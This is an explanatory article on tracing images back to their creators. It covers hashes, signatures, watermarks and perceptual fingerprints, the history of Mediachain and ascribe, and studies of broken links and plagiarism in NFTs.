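# Tracing edited and AI-generated images back to their artists: from Mediachain to Content Credentials

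## How an image loses its link to the artist, and what can restore it

Image provenance is the history of a picture: who made it, when, with what tools and from which earlier pictures. Paintings have long had records of this history, in gallery receipts and on the backs of canvases. Digital images are harder to track because anyone can copy one, alter the copy and post it elsewhere, and the record is usually stored in a part of the file that copying tools discard. Since the mid-2010s, several groups have tried to keep the record attached or help people find it again. Start-ups and art registries have used public ledgers, camera and software makers have put signed histories inside the file, and researchers have looked for ways to credit the artists whose work was used to train an image generator. Each scheme can be judged by whether a stranger with only a degraded copy could find the right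 artist, and by how often it would lead them to the wrong one.

On 8 January 2015, David Bowie's 68th birthday, the British illustrator Helen Green posted an animated GIF of the singer on Tumblr. It runs through 29 drawings of his changing hairstyles, and she estimated that it took her about 35 hours (Adams, 2015, *Helen Green talks about that Bowie animation*, on Bowie's website). Bowie died a year later, and the GIF spread across the internet. In 2016 Newsweek looked for copies with TinEye, a search engine that takes an image as the query, and got 28 pages of results. People had shrunk many of the copies, stretched some, and cropped others, which cut off Green's signature in the lower-right corner.

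Even 28 pages is probably a large undercount, since TinEye does not typically index images from Facebook, Instagram or Twitter. The results are also just web pages where the picture appears, and possibly none of them mentions Green. The oldest result may not be the original, because a search engine records only when it first found an image. TinEye visits stock-photo sites and curated collections more often than the rest of the web, so it can easily index a copy before the original.

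### Where the link breaks

An image loses its signature first, because artists sign in a corner to avoid spoiling the picture, and cropping removes the corners. A visible mark can also mislead. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), warns that people can forge one onto an image where it does not belong.

Most image files also contain embedded metadata, which is text that does not show in the picture. Cameras write Exif fields, such as the time of the exposure. Artists and agencies fill in IPTC fields, named after the International Press Telecommunications Council, which include the creator's name and a copyright notice. XMP is a more general format from Adobe that software often uses to store the same information. Anyone who opens the file can edit these fields, so a thief can type in a new name. More often, the fields are lost. Uploading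 Green's GIF to Facebook stripped them, according to Newsweek. When IPTC tested social media sites in 2016, it found that some kept the metadata in full-size images but dropped it from rescaled ones, perhaps without their engineers noticing.

A screenshot removes more information. The phone or computer saves the colours on its display to a new file, with a new date and no record of the original file. A screenshot of Green's GIF also keeps only one frame of the animation. OpenAI attaches more elaborate metadata, in the form of signed provenance records, to the images that ChatGPT generates, but warns users that a screenshot or a file conversion can remove these too.

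In an invented example, an artist posts a square illustration, 2,000 pixels on each side, with her signature in the lower-right corner and her name in the metadata. A second person crops it to the upper-left part, keeping 70% of each side, writes a caption across it and posts the result. The crop has 1.96 million of the original 4 million pixels, or 49%, and no signature. A third person sees it on a phone whose screen is 1,080 pixels wide and posts a screenshot. The picture in the screenshot has about 1.2 million pixels, and the only name shown is the second person's account name.

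### Tools that prove something about a file

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and with a sound function there is no known practical way to find two files that share one. Even the smallest edit gives a very different hash. In the announcement of his timestamping software, OpenTimestamps, Bitcoin developer Peter Todd changed the last byte of the last transaction in a Bitcoin block from 00 to 01. The hash that summarises the block's transactions went from 007ee445… to 87808e5a…. The two 64-character hashes match in 2 places, while about 4 matches would be expected by chance. *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), from the British communications regulator Ofcom, explains that the same is true of images, where changing one pixel gives a hash with no similarity to the old one.

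A hash inside a provenance record therefore works as a seal, which provenance engineers call a hard binding. Anyone can recompute a file's hash and compare it with the one in the record. This is a good way to catch tampering, but it can't trace a captioned crop or a screenshot back to the artist, because their hashes are unrelated to the original's. Even the artist's own post may fail the check if the site recompressed it on upload.

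The hash also doesn't show who wrote the record. A digital signature can, using a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. In a toy version of RSA, a widely used signature system, the public key might be the pair 3 and 33, and the private key 7. If the hash of the illustration is 4, the artist raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as her signature. To check it, a stranger raises 16 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If somebody has altered the picture so that its hash is now 5, the check fails. Real keys run to hundreds of digits, because anyone could work out the private key from numbers as small as these.

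The stranger still has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a signed statement, from an organisation called a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular person, company or device. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that publishes a standard for signed provenance records, relies on X.509 certificates, the technology behind secure websites and signed PDFs (C2PA, 2025). These certificates identify the signer, who may not be the artist. A thief with a valid certificate can sign a stolen illustration and the signature will still pass verification, which is why Young and colleagues stress that a record deserves only as much trust as its signer.

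Timing can help settle a dispute between two signers, and a ledger timestamp is one way to prove that a file existed by a certain date. A ledger is a shared list of records that people can add to but not rewrite. In a blockchain such as Bitcoin's, many parties hold copies and agree on the order of the entries. In Todd's example, the hash of a file containing the words "Hello World!" went into a Bitcoin transaction. Bitcoin hashes the transactions of a block together in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash is left, which goes into the block's dated header. Any change to the file would change every hash computed from it, so the file must have existed by the block's date, 28 May 2015, which is very likely right to within two or three hours. The same pairing lets OpenTimestamps timestamp 10,000 files with one transaction, and about 14 pairing steps link any one file to the hash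 in that transaction.

The stranger learns from a timestamp that some exact data existed by some date. If the second person in the example timestamps the captioned crop, and the artist never timestamped anything, the only proof on the ledger belongs to the wrong person. Todd himself acknowledges that a timestamp on a gallery's sales receipt does not show that the receipt is genuine, though it narrows down when someone could have faked it.

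### Tools that recognise a changed picture

Hashes, signatures and ledger entries all depend on having the exact file or another way to find the record. Two techniques work from the picture itself. From here on, "watermark" means an invisible signal in the pixels that carries a short identifier. A fingerprint is a compact description that software computes from the image and compares with a registry, without adding anything to the image. C2PA calls both soft bindings. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, compared many systems of both types.

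A signal too faint to see can still be read by averaging over many pixels, as a toy design shows. A secret random rule assigns each of the illustration's 4 million pixels to one of 32 groups, and within its group to a plus set or a minus set. Each group stores one bit. To write a 1, the software makes the group's plus pixels one step brighter and its minus pixels one step darker, on a scale of 256 steps. To write a 0, it does the opposite. Anyone who knows the rule can read the bit by subtracting the minus set's average brightness from the plus set's. The drawing's own light and dark areas nearly cancel out because the sets are random. With 125,000 pixels in a group and brightness that varies by about 50 steps across the drawing, they typically leave a difference of 0.3 of a step, compared with 2 steps from the signal. The 32 bits give over 4 billion possible identifiers.

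The captioned crop halves the number of pixels and raises the leftover noise to about 0.4, so the message should still be readable where the caption does not cover it. The screenshot destroys the toy watermark because rescaling blends neighbouring plus and minus pixels, and the reader can no longer tell which pixel is which. Practical systems hide the signal in coarser features of the picture, or train one neural network to write it and another to read it from damaged copies. How well the signal survives varies a good deal with the method and the edit. Watermarking also has two limits unrelated to damage. Somebody has to add the watermark before the image is released, so it cannot help with a GIF that has been circulating since 2015. The identifier is also only a number, so somebody has to run a database that connects it to a record.

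Fingerprints do work on old images. TinEye ignores file names and metadata, and instead computes a fingerprint of the query image and compares it with every image in its index. The simplest fingerprints are perceptual hashes, short codes that change little when someone compresses or resizes the picture. Ofcom describes a method that turns the image grey, shrinks it, divides it into a 5 by 5 grid, and gives each cell a 1 or 0 depending on whether it is brighter than the overall average. The code for Ofcom's sample picture is 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011.

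On the artist's illustration, each cell would cover 160,000 of the original pixels. Changing one pixel from black to white moves the cell's average by less than two thousandths of a brightness step. A digit can flip only if its cell's average was already almost exactly on the dividing line, so the code almost always stays the same. The edited file's cryptographic hash, however, bears no resemblance to the original's.

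Cropping damages this type of code more. The software lays a new 5 by 5 grid over whatever image it receives, so on the captioned crop the grid's right-hand column covers a strip that was previously in the third and fourth columns. Many digits then describe different parts of the drawing. More sophisticated fingerprints work better on cropped images, and TinEye's finds cropped copies.

A lookup that tolerates changes to an image can also return a false match, tying the image to a record that belongs to a different one. For an artist this is worse than no result, because someone else gets the credit. Ofcom's 25-bit code has about 33.6 million possible values. Newsweek put the number of photos uploaded to the internet in 2016 at 1.8 billion a day, which is more than 50 new photos a day for every value. Serious systems use longer codes, but they also accept near misses, and every image in the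 registry is another chance for a false match. Kazempourradi and colleagues say that a service with millions of images needs a false-match rate of at most one in ten million per comparison. At that rate, a query against ten million images would produce one false match on average. Loosening the threshold finds more damaged copies but also produces more false matches.

### Four questions about one picture

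Even when an image is matched to the correct record, what we learn depends on what the record contains. Who made an image, what they made it from, whether they used AI and who holds the rights are separate questions, even for Green's GIF. Green made it from photographs, though not always the obvious ones. Her reference for the Bowie of "Ashes to Ashes" was his 1976 mugshot, because he was facing the right way. She drew in pencil, then coloured and animated the drawings on a computer, without an image generator. Her name alone does not establish who may license the GIF or whether any of the photographers has a claim.

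The captioned crop is a derivative, meaning an image made by altering, cropping or combining earlier ones. An accurate record of it would credit two people for different contributions, but most tools cover only part of this. Core C2PA records describe the tools and edits used, and can declare the use of AI. According to IPTC's guide for publishers (2026), the creator's or publisher's name goes in a separate identity statement, and rights information in another. A record can therefore be valid and complete under the core standard without naming the artist.

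OpenAI's watermark is even narrower in scope. It indicates that one of the company's tools probably processed the image, but OpenAI says it does not identify an author or owner, or show whether the model was editing a picture the user had uploaded. If the second person had used ChatGPT to tidy up the crop before posting it, a checker could correctly report OpenAI's involvement in an illustration the artist had drawn by hand, without helping the stranger find her name.

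## Mediachain: a shared ledger searched by image

Image search can find copies of a picture without identifying who made it. *Who Created That Image* (Nisselson, 2016) quotes the photographer Dan Taylor on a fisheye shot he took at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Dublin. The organisers used it in their marketing, and bloggers and journalists reused it. When Taylor ran a Google image search, his name first appeared on the 19th page of results. He didn't much blame the people who had used the picture, since they had no way to find out who took it.

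Evan Nisselson's firm, LDV Capital, had invested in Mediachain Labs, a New York start-up that wanted image search to return a signed statement about the work instead of a list of web pages. In *Blockchain Workshop Position Statement*, Mediachain co-founder Denis Nazarov imagined a browser in which anyone could right-click an image and learn at once who made it. They could then send the artist a small payment or tell the artist where they had found the picture.

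### From Mine to Mediachain Labs

Nazarov's co-founder was Jesse Walden, who had worked in music management, streaming and concert promotion, according to Copyright and Technology's *Spotify Acquires Blockchain Startup Mediachain* (2017). They first called the company Mine. LLRX's *The Mediachain Project* dates Nazarov's post introducing Mediachain to 2 January 2016.

CoinDesk's profile *Mediachain is Using Blockchain to Create a Global Rights Database* (February 2016) explains why Walden wanted a system without a central owner. In 2008 technology and music companies had begun a Global Repertoire Database, which was supposed to list who owned which songs. They put in between €23 million and €32 million, then missed deadlines and fought over funding until the project fell apart. Walden concluded that such a database has to be decentralised. The example is not very strong evidence for this,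 because a decentralised project can also miss deadlines and run out of money.

The founders started with images because people copy them more easily than any other medium, and with museums because many already published their catalogues as open data. Mediachain's first server, *L-SPACE*, was a proof of concept that could load the catalogues of the Museum of Modern Art in New York and the Tate in London. The developers suggested leaving out the Tate's works by Turner during testing because they formed such a large cluster.

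On 1 June 2016 the company announced $1.5 million in seed funding, led by the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Union Square Ventures. Business Insider's *This startup wants to document every scrap of media in the world* reported that the database already covered 2 million photos, although the product had not yet reached an alpha release.

### How a record worked

If the artist with the square illustration had used Mediachain, she would first have written a short statement giving her name, the title, the date and perhaps an email or Bitcoin address, and signed it with her private key. As with any signature, this would not have proved that she drew the picture.

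The statement would next go into IPFS (the InterPlanetary File System), a peer-to-peer storage network in which a file's address is a hash of its contents. Anyone who fetches the statement can therefore check it against the address. However, IPFS does not guarantee that a file will stay available, because every computer holding a copy could delete it or go offline.

A hash of the statement would then go into a Bitcoin transaction, which would date the statement as it did Peter Todd's "Hello World!" file. Bitcoin Magazine's *Mediachain* explains why the company did not put the whole statement there. The part of a Bitcoin transaction meant for extra data held only 40 bytes, which is enough for a 32-byte hash but not for a typical photo caption. A new blockchain could have had more room, but few computers would have secured it, and someone who controlled more than half of their computing power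 could have rewritten its history.

Finally, a stranger with a copy of the illustration would submit it to a search service, which would look for a matching fingerprint in its index and return the work's identifier. The stranger could then use the identifier to fetch the artist's statement and check the signature and date. Walden compared the technique to Shazam, which identifies songs from a short recording, and to Google's reverse image search.

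Of these four steps, only the dating needs a blockchain. Anyone can check a signature offline, and IPFS detects changes to a file without a ledger. Visual search doesn't need one either, since TinEye does it with a private index. Mediachain's search program, the indexer, was a separate client that copied new records into its own index.

In Mediachain's design, the ledger also tracked corrections. An IPFS address depends on the contents of the file, so a corrected statement gets a new address, and people with the old address would not know about it. Mediachain therefore stored each record as a chain of small entries, each pointing back to the one before. A shared journal listed the latest entry for every work. To read a record, the software looked up the latest entry in the journal, followed the pointers back, and combined the entries. If two people had different journals, they could see different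 histories for the same picture, so the operators had to agree on one journal.

A Mediachain blockchain entry could prove only when someone had added a record and that nobody had tampered with it since, according to SiliconANGLE's *Blockchain-powered image attribution engine launches to credit creators* (2016). Business Insider made a broader claim, telling its readers that saving a photo to Mediachain would record their authorship forever.

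### Why the first claim did not win

A simple registry can treat whoever registers a work first as its author. Arkadiy Kukarkin, a Mediachain developer, argued against this in Brave New Coin's *Mediachain adds integrity layer to online content*. Billions of works existed before any such registry, and their creators had no reason to register them on the day it opened. Helen Green's GIF of David Bowie had been online for a year when Nazarov introduced Mediachain, and under a first-to-file rule any stranger could have claimed it. Kukarkin also thought the rule would encourage plagiarism and false claims, harming the people who knew least about the technology.

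Mediachain let several parties make statements about the same work. When someone submitted an image, the software searched the library for it. If it found a match, it attached the new statement to the same identifier and recorded who had made each statement. A museum might supply the date and the photographer's name, and a picture agency might add the licence terms. If someone had already claimed an artist's work as their own, the artist could still add her own statement alongside the false one.

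This is fairer to the artist but leaves the stranger with more work. A first-to-file registry gives one answer, which may be wrong, while Mediachain could give two contradictory answers, both with valid signatures. The earlier date would not show which was right, because Mediachain was designed around the possibility that the first person to register an image might not be its author.

The founders expected people to judge claims of authorship by reputation. "I could claim I made the Mona Lisa," Nazarov told CoinDesk, but he said people would rely on others they trusted to vouch for a statement, much as readers trust Wikipedia. Museums would come first because they already had a reputation.

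That could work well for the Mona Lisa, but it's harder to see how it would for an illustrator with a Tumblr account, whose pictures no museum has catalogued. Her friends could vouch for her, but a thief could open a dozen accounts and use them to vouch for himself. CoinDesk's profile does not explain how the reputation system would distinguish the illustrator from the thief.

Linking statements automatically also made false matches more serious. Two photographers standing side by side at a press conference can take nearly identical pictures. If the software matched the two pictures by mistake, it would put both photographers' statements under one identifier, and from then on even an exact copy of either picture would lead to both names.

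### The test network

Mediachain Labs opened a public test network, or testnet, so that developers could try the design on shared data. Its documentation, *The Mediachain testnet*, lists known limitations.

One was speed. The network could take about 150 new works a second, from around 20 contributors writing at once. That is roughly 13 million a day, which is plenty for museum catalogues. The network could have registered the 2 million photos of June 2016 in less than four hours. But Newsweek estimated that people uploaded 1.8 billion photos a day in 2016, and registering one day's uploads would have taken about 139 days.

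A more fundamental limit was on who could run the journal. The computers that maintained it, called transactors, used the Raft algorithm to agree on its contents. They elected a leader, which received each new entry and copied it to the others. An entry became final once a majority had it. Anyone setting up their own network needed at least three transactors, enough for the journal to survive the crash of any one.

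Raft is designed to handle computers that crash, but not computers whose operators are dishonest. A dishonest operator whose computer was the leader could drop an artist's entries or alter them before sending them to the other computers. Because Raft lacks protection against dishonest members, which engineers call Byzantine tolerance, Mediachain Labs ran all the transactors itself.

Mediachain also kept its structured records in a centralised database, Amazon's DynamoDB, because the IPFS team had not finished the format the company planned to use for them. The original metadata and small thumbnails of the pictures still went to IPFS by default.

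The contributors' software could also create new entries and link them, but could not update existing ones. A sample record in the documentation shows why this matters. It describes a Getty photograph of Alfred Hitchcock at a 1956 film premiere, and its "artist" field contains "Michael Ochs Archives", the collection the picture belongs to. The photographer, Earl Leaf, appears only in a credit at the end of the caption. A program that read the artist field would have credited an archive, even though the search had found the right picture and record.

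Mediachain's design allowed for such mistakes by keeping the original Getty data, along with the version of the translator, the small program that had converted it. Somebody could write a better translator and process the data again, but the new result could not replace the old entry until the software supported updates. The developers expected to fix this very soon.

These limits are hard to reconcile with Union Square Ventures' *Mediachain*, a post explaining the firm's investment, which calls the system "completely decentralized", with no central point of control or failure. On the testnet, one company controlled every computer that could add to the journal and also ran the public search server. If it had refused an artist's entry or switched off its machines, she could not have gone to another operator on the same network.

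Mediachain's data and code were open enough that anyone could read the records, submit new ones, run their own copy of the indexer, or start a separate network. This gave people a way to leave that most commercial databases do not offer. But a separate network would have its own journal, and the two journals could hold conflicting records about the same picture.

Mediachain Labs may later have decided against using a blockchain for most of the work. An undated description in Cypherhunter's *MediaChain*, apparently from the project itself, presents Mediachain as a database for billions of small records and contrasts it with blockchain-based systems. This inference depends on the description being genuine and having come after the testnet.

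### The Attribution Engine

The company released its main product for the public, the Attribution Engine, on 26 October 2016. According to Bitcoin Magazine's *Mediachain Labs Launches Blockchain-Based Content Attribution Engine*, a blogger searched the library for a picture, then copied HTML into a post. The HTML automatically displayed the credit with the image.

This removed the nuisance of adding credits, which is one common reason they are missing. But the credit was in the blog's HTML, so a reader who saved the picture and posted the file elsewhere would lose it. The Attribution Engine also could not yet share images directly to social media sites, where much of this copying happens.

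Users could also search the library by uploading a picture. According to SiliconANGLE, the service could identify over 125 million images from more than 30 platforms, and the company was aiming for a billion. If the service found no exact match, it suggested similar pictures. These could help a blogger who needed any photo of a lighthouse, but they could mislead someone trying to find out who took a particular one, because a similar picture may well be by someone else.

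For the time being, the company accepted only Creative Commons images, which their owners have licensed for reuse, and only from sources it had verified, such as Flickr. This safeguard was much simpler than a reputation system, but it could not prevent every false claim, because a Flickr user can upload someone else's picture and put a Creative Commons licence on it. It also excluded most working artists, who had to wait for a creators' version that was still in private beta.

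### Finding a cropped copy

Brave New Coin wrote that cropping, filtering or other subtle edits would not prevent a match. The founders suggested to CoinDesk that Tumblr users could look up even images that later creators had altered substantially.

The method was probably more sophisticated than Ofcom's 25-bit code. Walden spoke of perceptual fingerprinting, while the company's GitHub description of the indexer mentions deep neural networks. Such a network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and developers train it to give similar lists to pictures they consider alike. The software looks up a picture by finding the most similar lists in the index.

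The results then depend on which images the developers consider alike. To trace artists, they would train the network to place a drawing close to its own crops and screenshots and far from every other drawing, but for a good stock-photo search, they would want two photographers' pictures of the same lighthouse to be close together. Technical.ly's *Attribution made easy* quotes the GitHub text, which describes an "aesthetics-weighted" search engine that balances a human-like sense of beauty against relevance. This sounds much more like stock-photo search. The text also mentions reverse image search, for which the company may have used a different method.

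Technical.ly also reported that the software would identify edited or filtered images as non-originals, but nothing in the quoted text supports this. Recognising two images as versions of the same picture does not establish which came first.

Mediachain Labs does not seem to have published any accuracy figures. The announcements and launch reports contain none, and the indexer's download page lists its description as "UNKNOWN". The claim about cropping is plausible, since TinEye could already find cropped copies in 2016. But nobody outside the company could tell how much of a picture could be missing before the search failed, or how often it returned the wrong picture. Later tests of fingerprints on cropped images used other systems, so they don't show how accurate Mediachain's search was.

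False matches were a serious concern because the library was so large. At Kazempourradi and colleagues' limit of one false match in ten million comparisons, a search of 125 million images would return an average of 12.5 false matches, and a search of the billion images the company hoped to reach would return 100. An average of one false match per hundred searches of 125 million images would require a rate of about one in 12.5 billion comparisons. A service can reduce the harm by showing only the closest match, which will usually be right if the picture is in the library. If the picture isn't in the library, the closest match is always wrong, and showing it as the answer credits the wrong artist.

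### Char Mullin's drawing

Around the time of the launch, Technical.ly came across a case that seemed to suit the product. Char Mullin, an artist in London, had posted a drawing on Tumblr that received more than 90,000 notes, Tumblr's count of likes, shares and replies. A friend later saw it on Facebook, where someone had posted it with the comment "this!!!" and no credit or link. He thought he recognised it, so he sent Mullin a screenshot and asked if the drawing was hers.

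Mediachain could have done what the friend did only if the drawing was in its library. The Attribution Engine took only Creative Commons images from verified sources, so an ordinary Tumblr drawing would probably not have been there unless Mullin had joined the private beta. Without the drawing, a search would have found nothing or returned a similar picture by another artist.

Even if the drawing was in the library, the software had to recognise it. The friend's screenshot was of a Facebook post, so it may well have included the comment, the poster's name and other parts of the page. Unless the friend cropped the screenshot first, the indexer would have had to find the drawing within a larger picture, which is harder than matching a resized copy.

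The match would also have had to lead to Mullin's own statement. A drawing this popular probably had many copies online, and if Mediachain had imported one from someone else's account, its record could have named the wrong person. Allowing several statements per work would have let Mullin add a correction, but only after she learned of the mistake.

Mediachain also depended on people running the search. The person who wrote "this!!!" could have asked around for the artist's name but apparently didn't. Nazarov's right-click menu was meant to make looking up the artist so easy that people would do it, but browser makers or social networks would have to build it in. Brave New Coin reported that the company would start trying to persuade sites like Facebook and Twitter only after it finished development.

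When Technical.ly's staff explained the product to Mullin, she called it "super amazing". The staff were enthusiastic for a different reason. They had used it to find photos for their own articles and thought it far better than anything else they had tried. They do not report searching for Mullin's drawing.

### The sale to Spotify

Spotify, the music streaming company, announced on 26 April 2017 that it had bought Mediachain Labs. Vanian (2017), in *Spotify Buys Startup To Help It Track Musician Royalties*, reported that the start-up had fewer than ten employees and had raised about $2 million. Spotify did not disclose the price.

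Spotify's interest was in music. In March 2016 it had agreed to pay $30 million to settle a dispute with American music publishers over unpaid royalties, and Walden had written that the company failed to pay because it didn't know whom to pay. SiliconANGLE's *With Mediachain acquisition, Spotify looks to apply blockchain to music licensing* (2017) noted that Mediachain's team had already been working on attribution for music. But Copyright and Technology pointed out that Mediachain had aimed its technology at images and artworks and had no deals with music services. Cooke's *Spotify acquires blockchain team at Mediachain Labs* (2017) concluded that Spotify wanted the people more than their past products.

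When the Mediachain team announced that it was joining Spotify, it described three years of work, including a prototype cryptocurrency for rewarding creators. The team said it was joining partly because blockchain developers had few ways to reach ordinary users and artists. RouteNote's *Spotify acquire Mediachain to help solve artist attribution issues on tracks* quotes the announcement at length. CoinDesk's *Spotify Acquires Blockchain Startup Mediachain* (2017) quotes the team's promise to hand Mediachain to the open-source community, with all the code and documentation under open licences.

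The promise covered the code, and the reports of the sale do not mention any plan to keep the Attribution Engine running. It is unclear what happened to it. By August 2018 both founders were partners at Andreessen Horowitz's cryptocurrency fund. The introduction to the firm's podcast *Crypto and the Evolution of Open Source* (Nazarov, Walden and Zuegel, 2018) treats Mediachain as part of the founders' past experience.

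If an artist's statement got a Bitcoin timestamp in 2016, the timestamp still exists, but the statement is still available on IPFS only if someone has kept hosting it. Someone who has only a screenshot can't find either without an index that recognises the picture, and the public index ran on the company's servers. Anyone may use the code to build another index, but they would have to collect the images again and pay to keep the search running.

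## Art registries and NFTs on blockchains

Mediachain tried to identify pictures already circulating. Other projects used blockchains to sell digital art, which meant recording who owned a work and, ideally, who had made it. One was ascribe, a German start-up that launched in January 2015. Its white paper, *Towards An Ownership Layer for the Internet* (McConaghy and Holtzman, 2015), describes how artists had sold digital work until then. Some sold a video work as a television and a recorder with its lid glued shut, and others put the file on a USB stick in a fancy case.

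### ascribe's registry

Artists uploaded their files to ascribe, which computed each file's hash and wrote it into a Bitcoin transaction with the artist's name, the date of the work and the licence. They could divide a work into numbered editions, each with its own identifier, which passed to the buyer's account when the edition was sold. A collector could check an edition's past owners, as long as every seller had used the service. The service also recorded loans to museums and consignments to galleries.

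Users of ascribe transferred rights by agreeing to its terms of service. The Bitcoin entries served as dated evidence but had no legal force of their own. McConaghy and Holtzman compared an entry to an artist mailing herself a USB stick of her work and leaving the envelope sealed, so that the postmark shows when she had the file. The postmark doesn't prove that she made the work, because someone who copied her drawing from Tumblr could do the same.

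ascribe's staff knew about this problem. Two of them co-wrote a working draft with De Filippi, McMullen and colleagues, *How Blockchains Can Support, Complement, or Supplement Intellectual Property*, which acknowledges that ascribe prohibited fraudulent registrations but had "no technical means" of dealing with them. The draft suggests user votes, reputation systems, help from museums, or machine learning as future remedies. McConaghy and Holtzman had planned to compare each new registration with earlier ones and alert the owners of similar works. This would help an artist who had already registered, but if the thief registered first, the alert would go to the thief.

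The company also built whereonthe.net, an image search that covered about 15 billion images and showed artists where their work had appeared online. The search ran separately from the registry when De Filippi and colleagues described it, so finding a copy did not lead directly to the artist's entry.

Trent McConaghy, one of ascribe's founders, wanted something more open than one company's database. In *Attribution, Licensing and Archival of the Cultural Commons*, he proposed a system with shared data formats and no central operator, where anyone could claim authorship, add licence terms and vouch for other people's claims. Users could search for similar pictures as well as exact files, and see how to license them. ascribe tried a small part of this with Creative Commons France. Users chose a Creative Commons licence on a web page, and ascribe wrote a hash of the licence to the blockchain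 alongside the hash of the picture. A permanent record suits these licences because the artist can't revoke them, but it would also permanently record a licence from someone who doesn't own the picture.

About a year after its launch, ascribe had reached close to 4,000 artists and more than 20 marketplaces and services, according to Brave New Coin's *Ascribe announces BigChainDB, a scalable blockchain database*. Bitcoin's limited capacity left ascribe little room to grow. One marketplace considering the service processed 100,000 photos a day, as many as the entire Bitcoin network's daily volume, according to ascribe's closing notice (2018). The team built its own blockchain database, BigchainDB, and in 2017 started Ocean Protocol, a project for sharing AI training data. ascribe stopped taking uploads on 3 September 2018 and promised to release the rest of its code. The Bitcoin entries still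 exist, but an artist can use one as evidence only if they kept the exact file.

### What an NFT records

A non-fungible token (NFT) is a unique blockchain entry that people can own and sell. Many NFTs are on Ethereum, a blockchain that can run small programs called smart contracts. Creating a token is called minting. Under ERC-721, a widely used standard, the contract stores a number for each token, along with the owner's address and usually a link. The address is a string of characters that corresponds to a cryptographic key and does not include a name.

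An NFT's contract usually holds a link to the picture because storing the whole picture on Ethereum is expensive. *Do NFTs' Owners Really Possess their Assets?* (Wang, Gao and Wei, 2022) gives the charge as 20,000 fee units for every 32 bytes. At the price per unit given in the paper, storing a one-megabyte illustration would cost about 94 ether, Ethereum's currency, worth more than $100,000 for most of 2022.

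Suppose the artist with the square illustration mints it as token 17. The contract stores the number 17, her address and a link to a metadata file. The metadata file contains the title, a description, perhaps her name, and a link to the image. A visitor's software has to follow both links to display the image. When she sells the token, the buyer's address replaces hers as the owner. Her address remains in the transaction history, but a stranger would have to know to look there and then work out whose address it was.

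Some contracts let the creator edit the link they contain. For *Understanding Security Issues in the NFT Ecosystem*, Das, Bose and colleagues (2021) checked the metadata links of 3.1 million tokens on OpenSea, the largest NFT marketplace, in June, September and December 2021. In the first three months 2.89% of the links changed, and in the next three 1.15% did. Not all of these changes were suspicious, since a creator may need to replace a broken link.

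If the metadata file is on an ordinary web server, whoever runs the server can replace the artist's name without changing the link or the blockchain record. An IPFS link prevents such a swap, though the file can still disappear. The image file has the same weaknesses, and it may be stored less securely than the metadata. Wang and colleagues found 48 collections that kept their metadata on decentralised storage or the blockchain but their images on ordinary servers.

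More than 19,000 images from CloneX, a Nike-backed collection made with the artist Takashi Murakami, disappeared for a few hours on 24 April 2025. Visitors instead saw a notice about the terms of service of Cloudflare, a company that delivers web content. 404 Media's *NFTs That Cost Millions Replaced With Error Message* reported that the project had moved to a free Cloudflare account. According to PC Gamer's *More than 19,000 NFT images briefly disappeared last week*, a consultant was moving the images between cloud servers after Nike had decided to close the studio behind them.

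A marketplace's closure could do more lasting damage. Hyperallergic's *Another NFT Platform Bites the Dust* (2026) reported that Nifty Gateway would shut down on 23 February 2026. Its servers held the metadata for 160,800 tokens in Wang and colleagues' sample, and the tokens' links to that metadata will work only if somebody keeps the servers running or moves the files. Das and colleagues also found that Nifty Gateway recorded sales in its own database while it held the tokens, so part of the ownership history was never on the blockchain.

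### How often the links fail

Wang and colleagues tried to follow every link for 6.2 million tokens over six months:

| Stage | Tokens remaining | Share of previous stage |
|---|---:|---:|
| In the sample | 6,234,141 | |
| Link to metadata found | 5,846,287 | 93.8% |
| Metadata retrieved | 4,566,766 | 78.1% |
| Link to image found | 3,992,859 | 87.4% |
| Image retrieved | 2,851,894 | 71.4% |

They retrieved images for less than 46% of the tokens. This probably exaggerates how much art people had lost, since a few tokens don't use this chain of links and many others weren't art. All the metadata links for 613,328 tokens from the card game Gods Unchained failed, although the game was operating normally. These tokens account for nearly half the loss at the metadata stage.

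The study's headline figure, that the images of 25.24% of contracts were inaccessible, is less useful because it seems to consist mostly of contracts that had no images. It corresponds to 3,118 contracts, exactly the number for which the researchers retrieved no metadata links, and they classified 3,123 contracts as empty because they contained no tokens.

Das and colleagues found that the image links of 32.3% of 12.2 million OpenSea tokens did not work. OpenSea still showed saved copies of about two thirds of these images, so a buyer might not notice the broken links. Expensive art was less exposed to this problem. *Dude, where's my NFT?* (2022) found that more than half of the digital artworks among the 1,000 most valuable NFTs in its OpenSea data had both their metadata and their images on the blockchain.

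### Anyone can mint a picture

A token can credit the wrong person even when every link works. Like a Bitcoin timestamp, it proves when someone registered something, not that they made it, because the contract doesn't check whether the person submitting a link is the artist.

The best-known figure on theft comes from OpenSea, which said that over 80% of the items made with its free minting tool were "plagiarized works, fake collections, and spam". The tool had let people mint without an upfront fee since December 2020. On 27 January 2022, OpenSea restricted free minting to five collections of up to 50 items each, according to The Block's *OpenSea reveals that over 80% of its free NFT mints were plagiarized* (2022). OpenSea gave the figure to explain this limit, which it withdrew with an apology after users objected, as PetaPixel's *Over 80% of NFTs Minted for Free on OpenSea Were Fake* (2022)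 reports.

That percentage covers only items made with the free tool. It also counts spam, which may not copy anyone else's work, so the share of plagiarised pictures could be much lower than 80%. Still, OpenSea had a strong reason not to publish such a number about itself. Withdrawing the limit made free minting as easy for thieves as before.

To measure copying directly, Das and colleagues computed perceptual hashes for almost 10 million OpenSea images and found 59,425 pairs from different collections with the same hash. They looked at 100 of the pairs and judged 90 to be visually identical. If that sample is representative, about 6,000 of the matches were false, even though the hashes were identical. Ten million images make about 50 trillion pairs, so even a tiny error rate can produce thousands of false matches.

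*Cybersquatting in Web3* (2025) studied collections that imitate popular ones. It reports 1,483,216 pairs of identical images across 208 official collections and 357 imitators. The number of different pictures copied may be much smaller, because a picture that appeared 1,000 times in an official collection and 1,000 times in an imitation would produce a million pairs by itself.

These studies compare tokens only with other tokens, so they miss stolen art that was minted only once. For example, if someone had taken Char Mullin's drawing from Tumblr and minted it once, there would have been no second token to match it. Even when two tokens match, it is possible that neither came from the artist.

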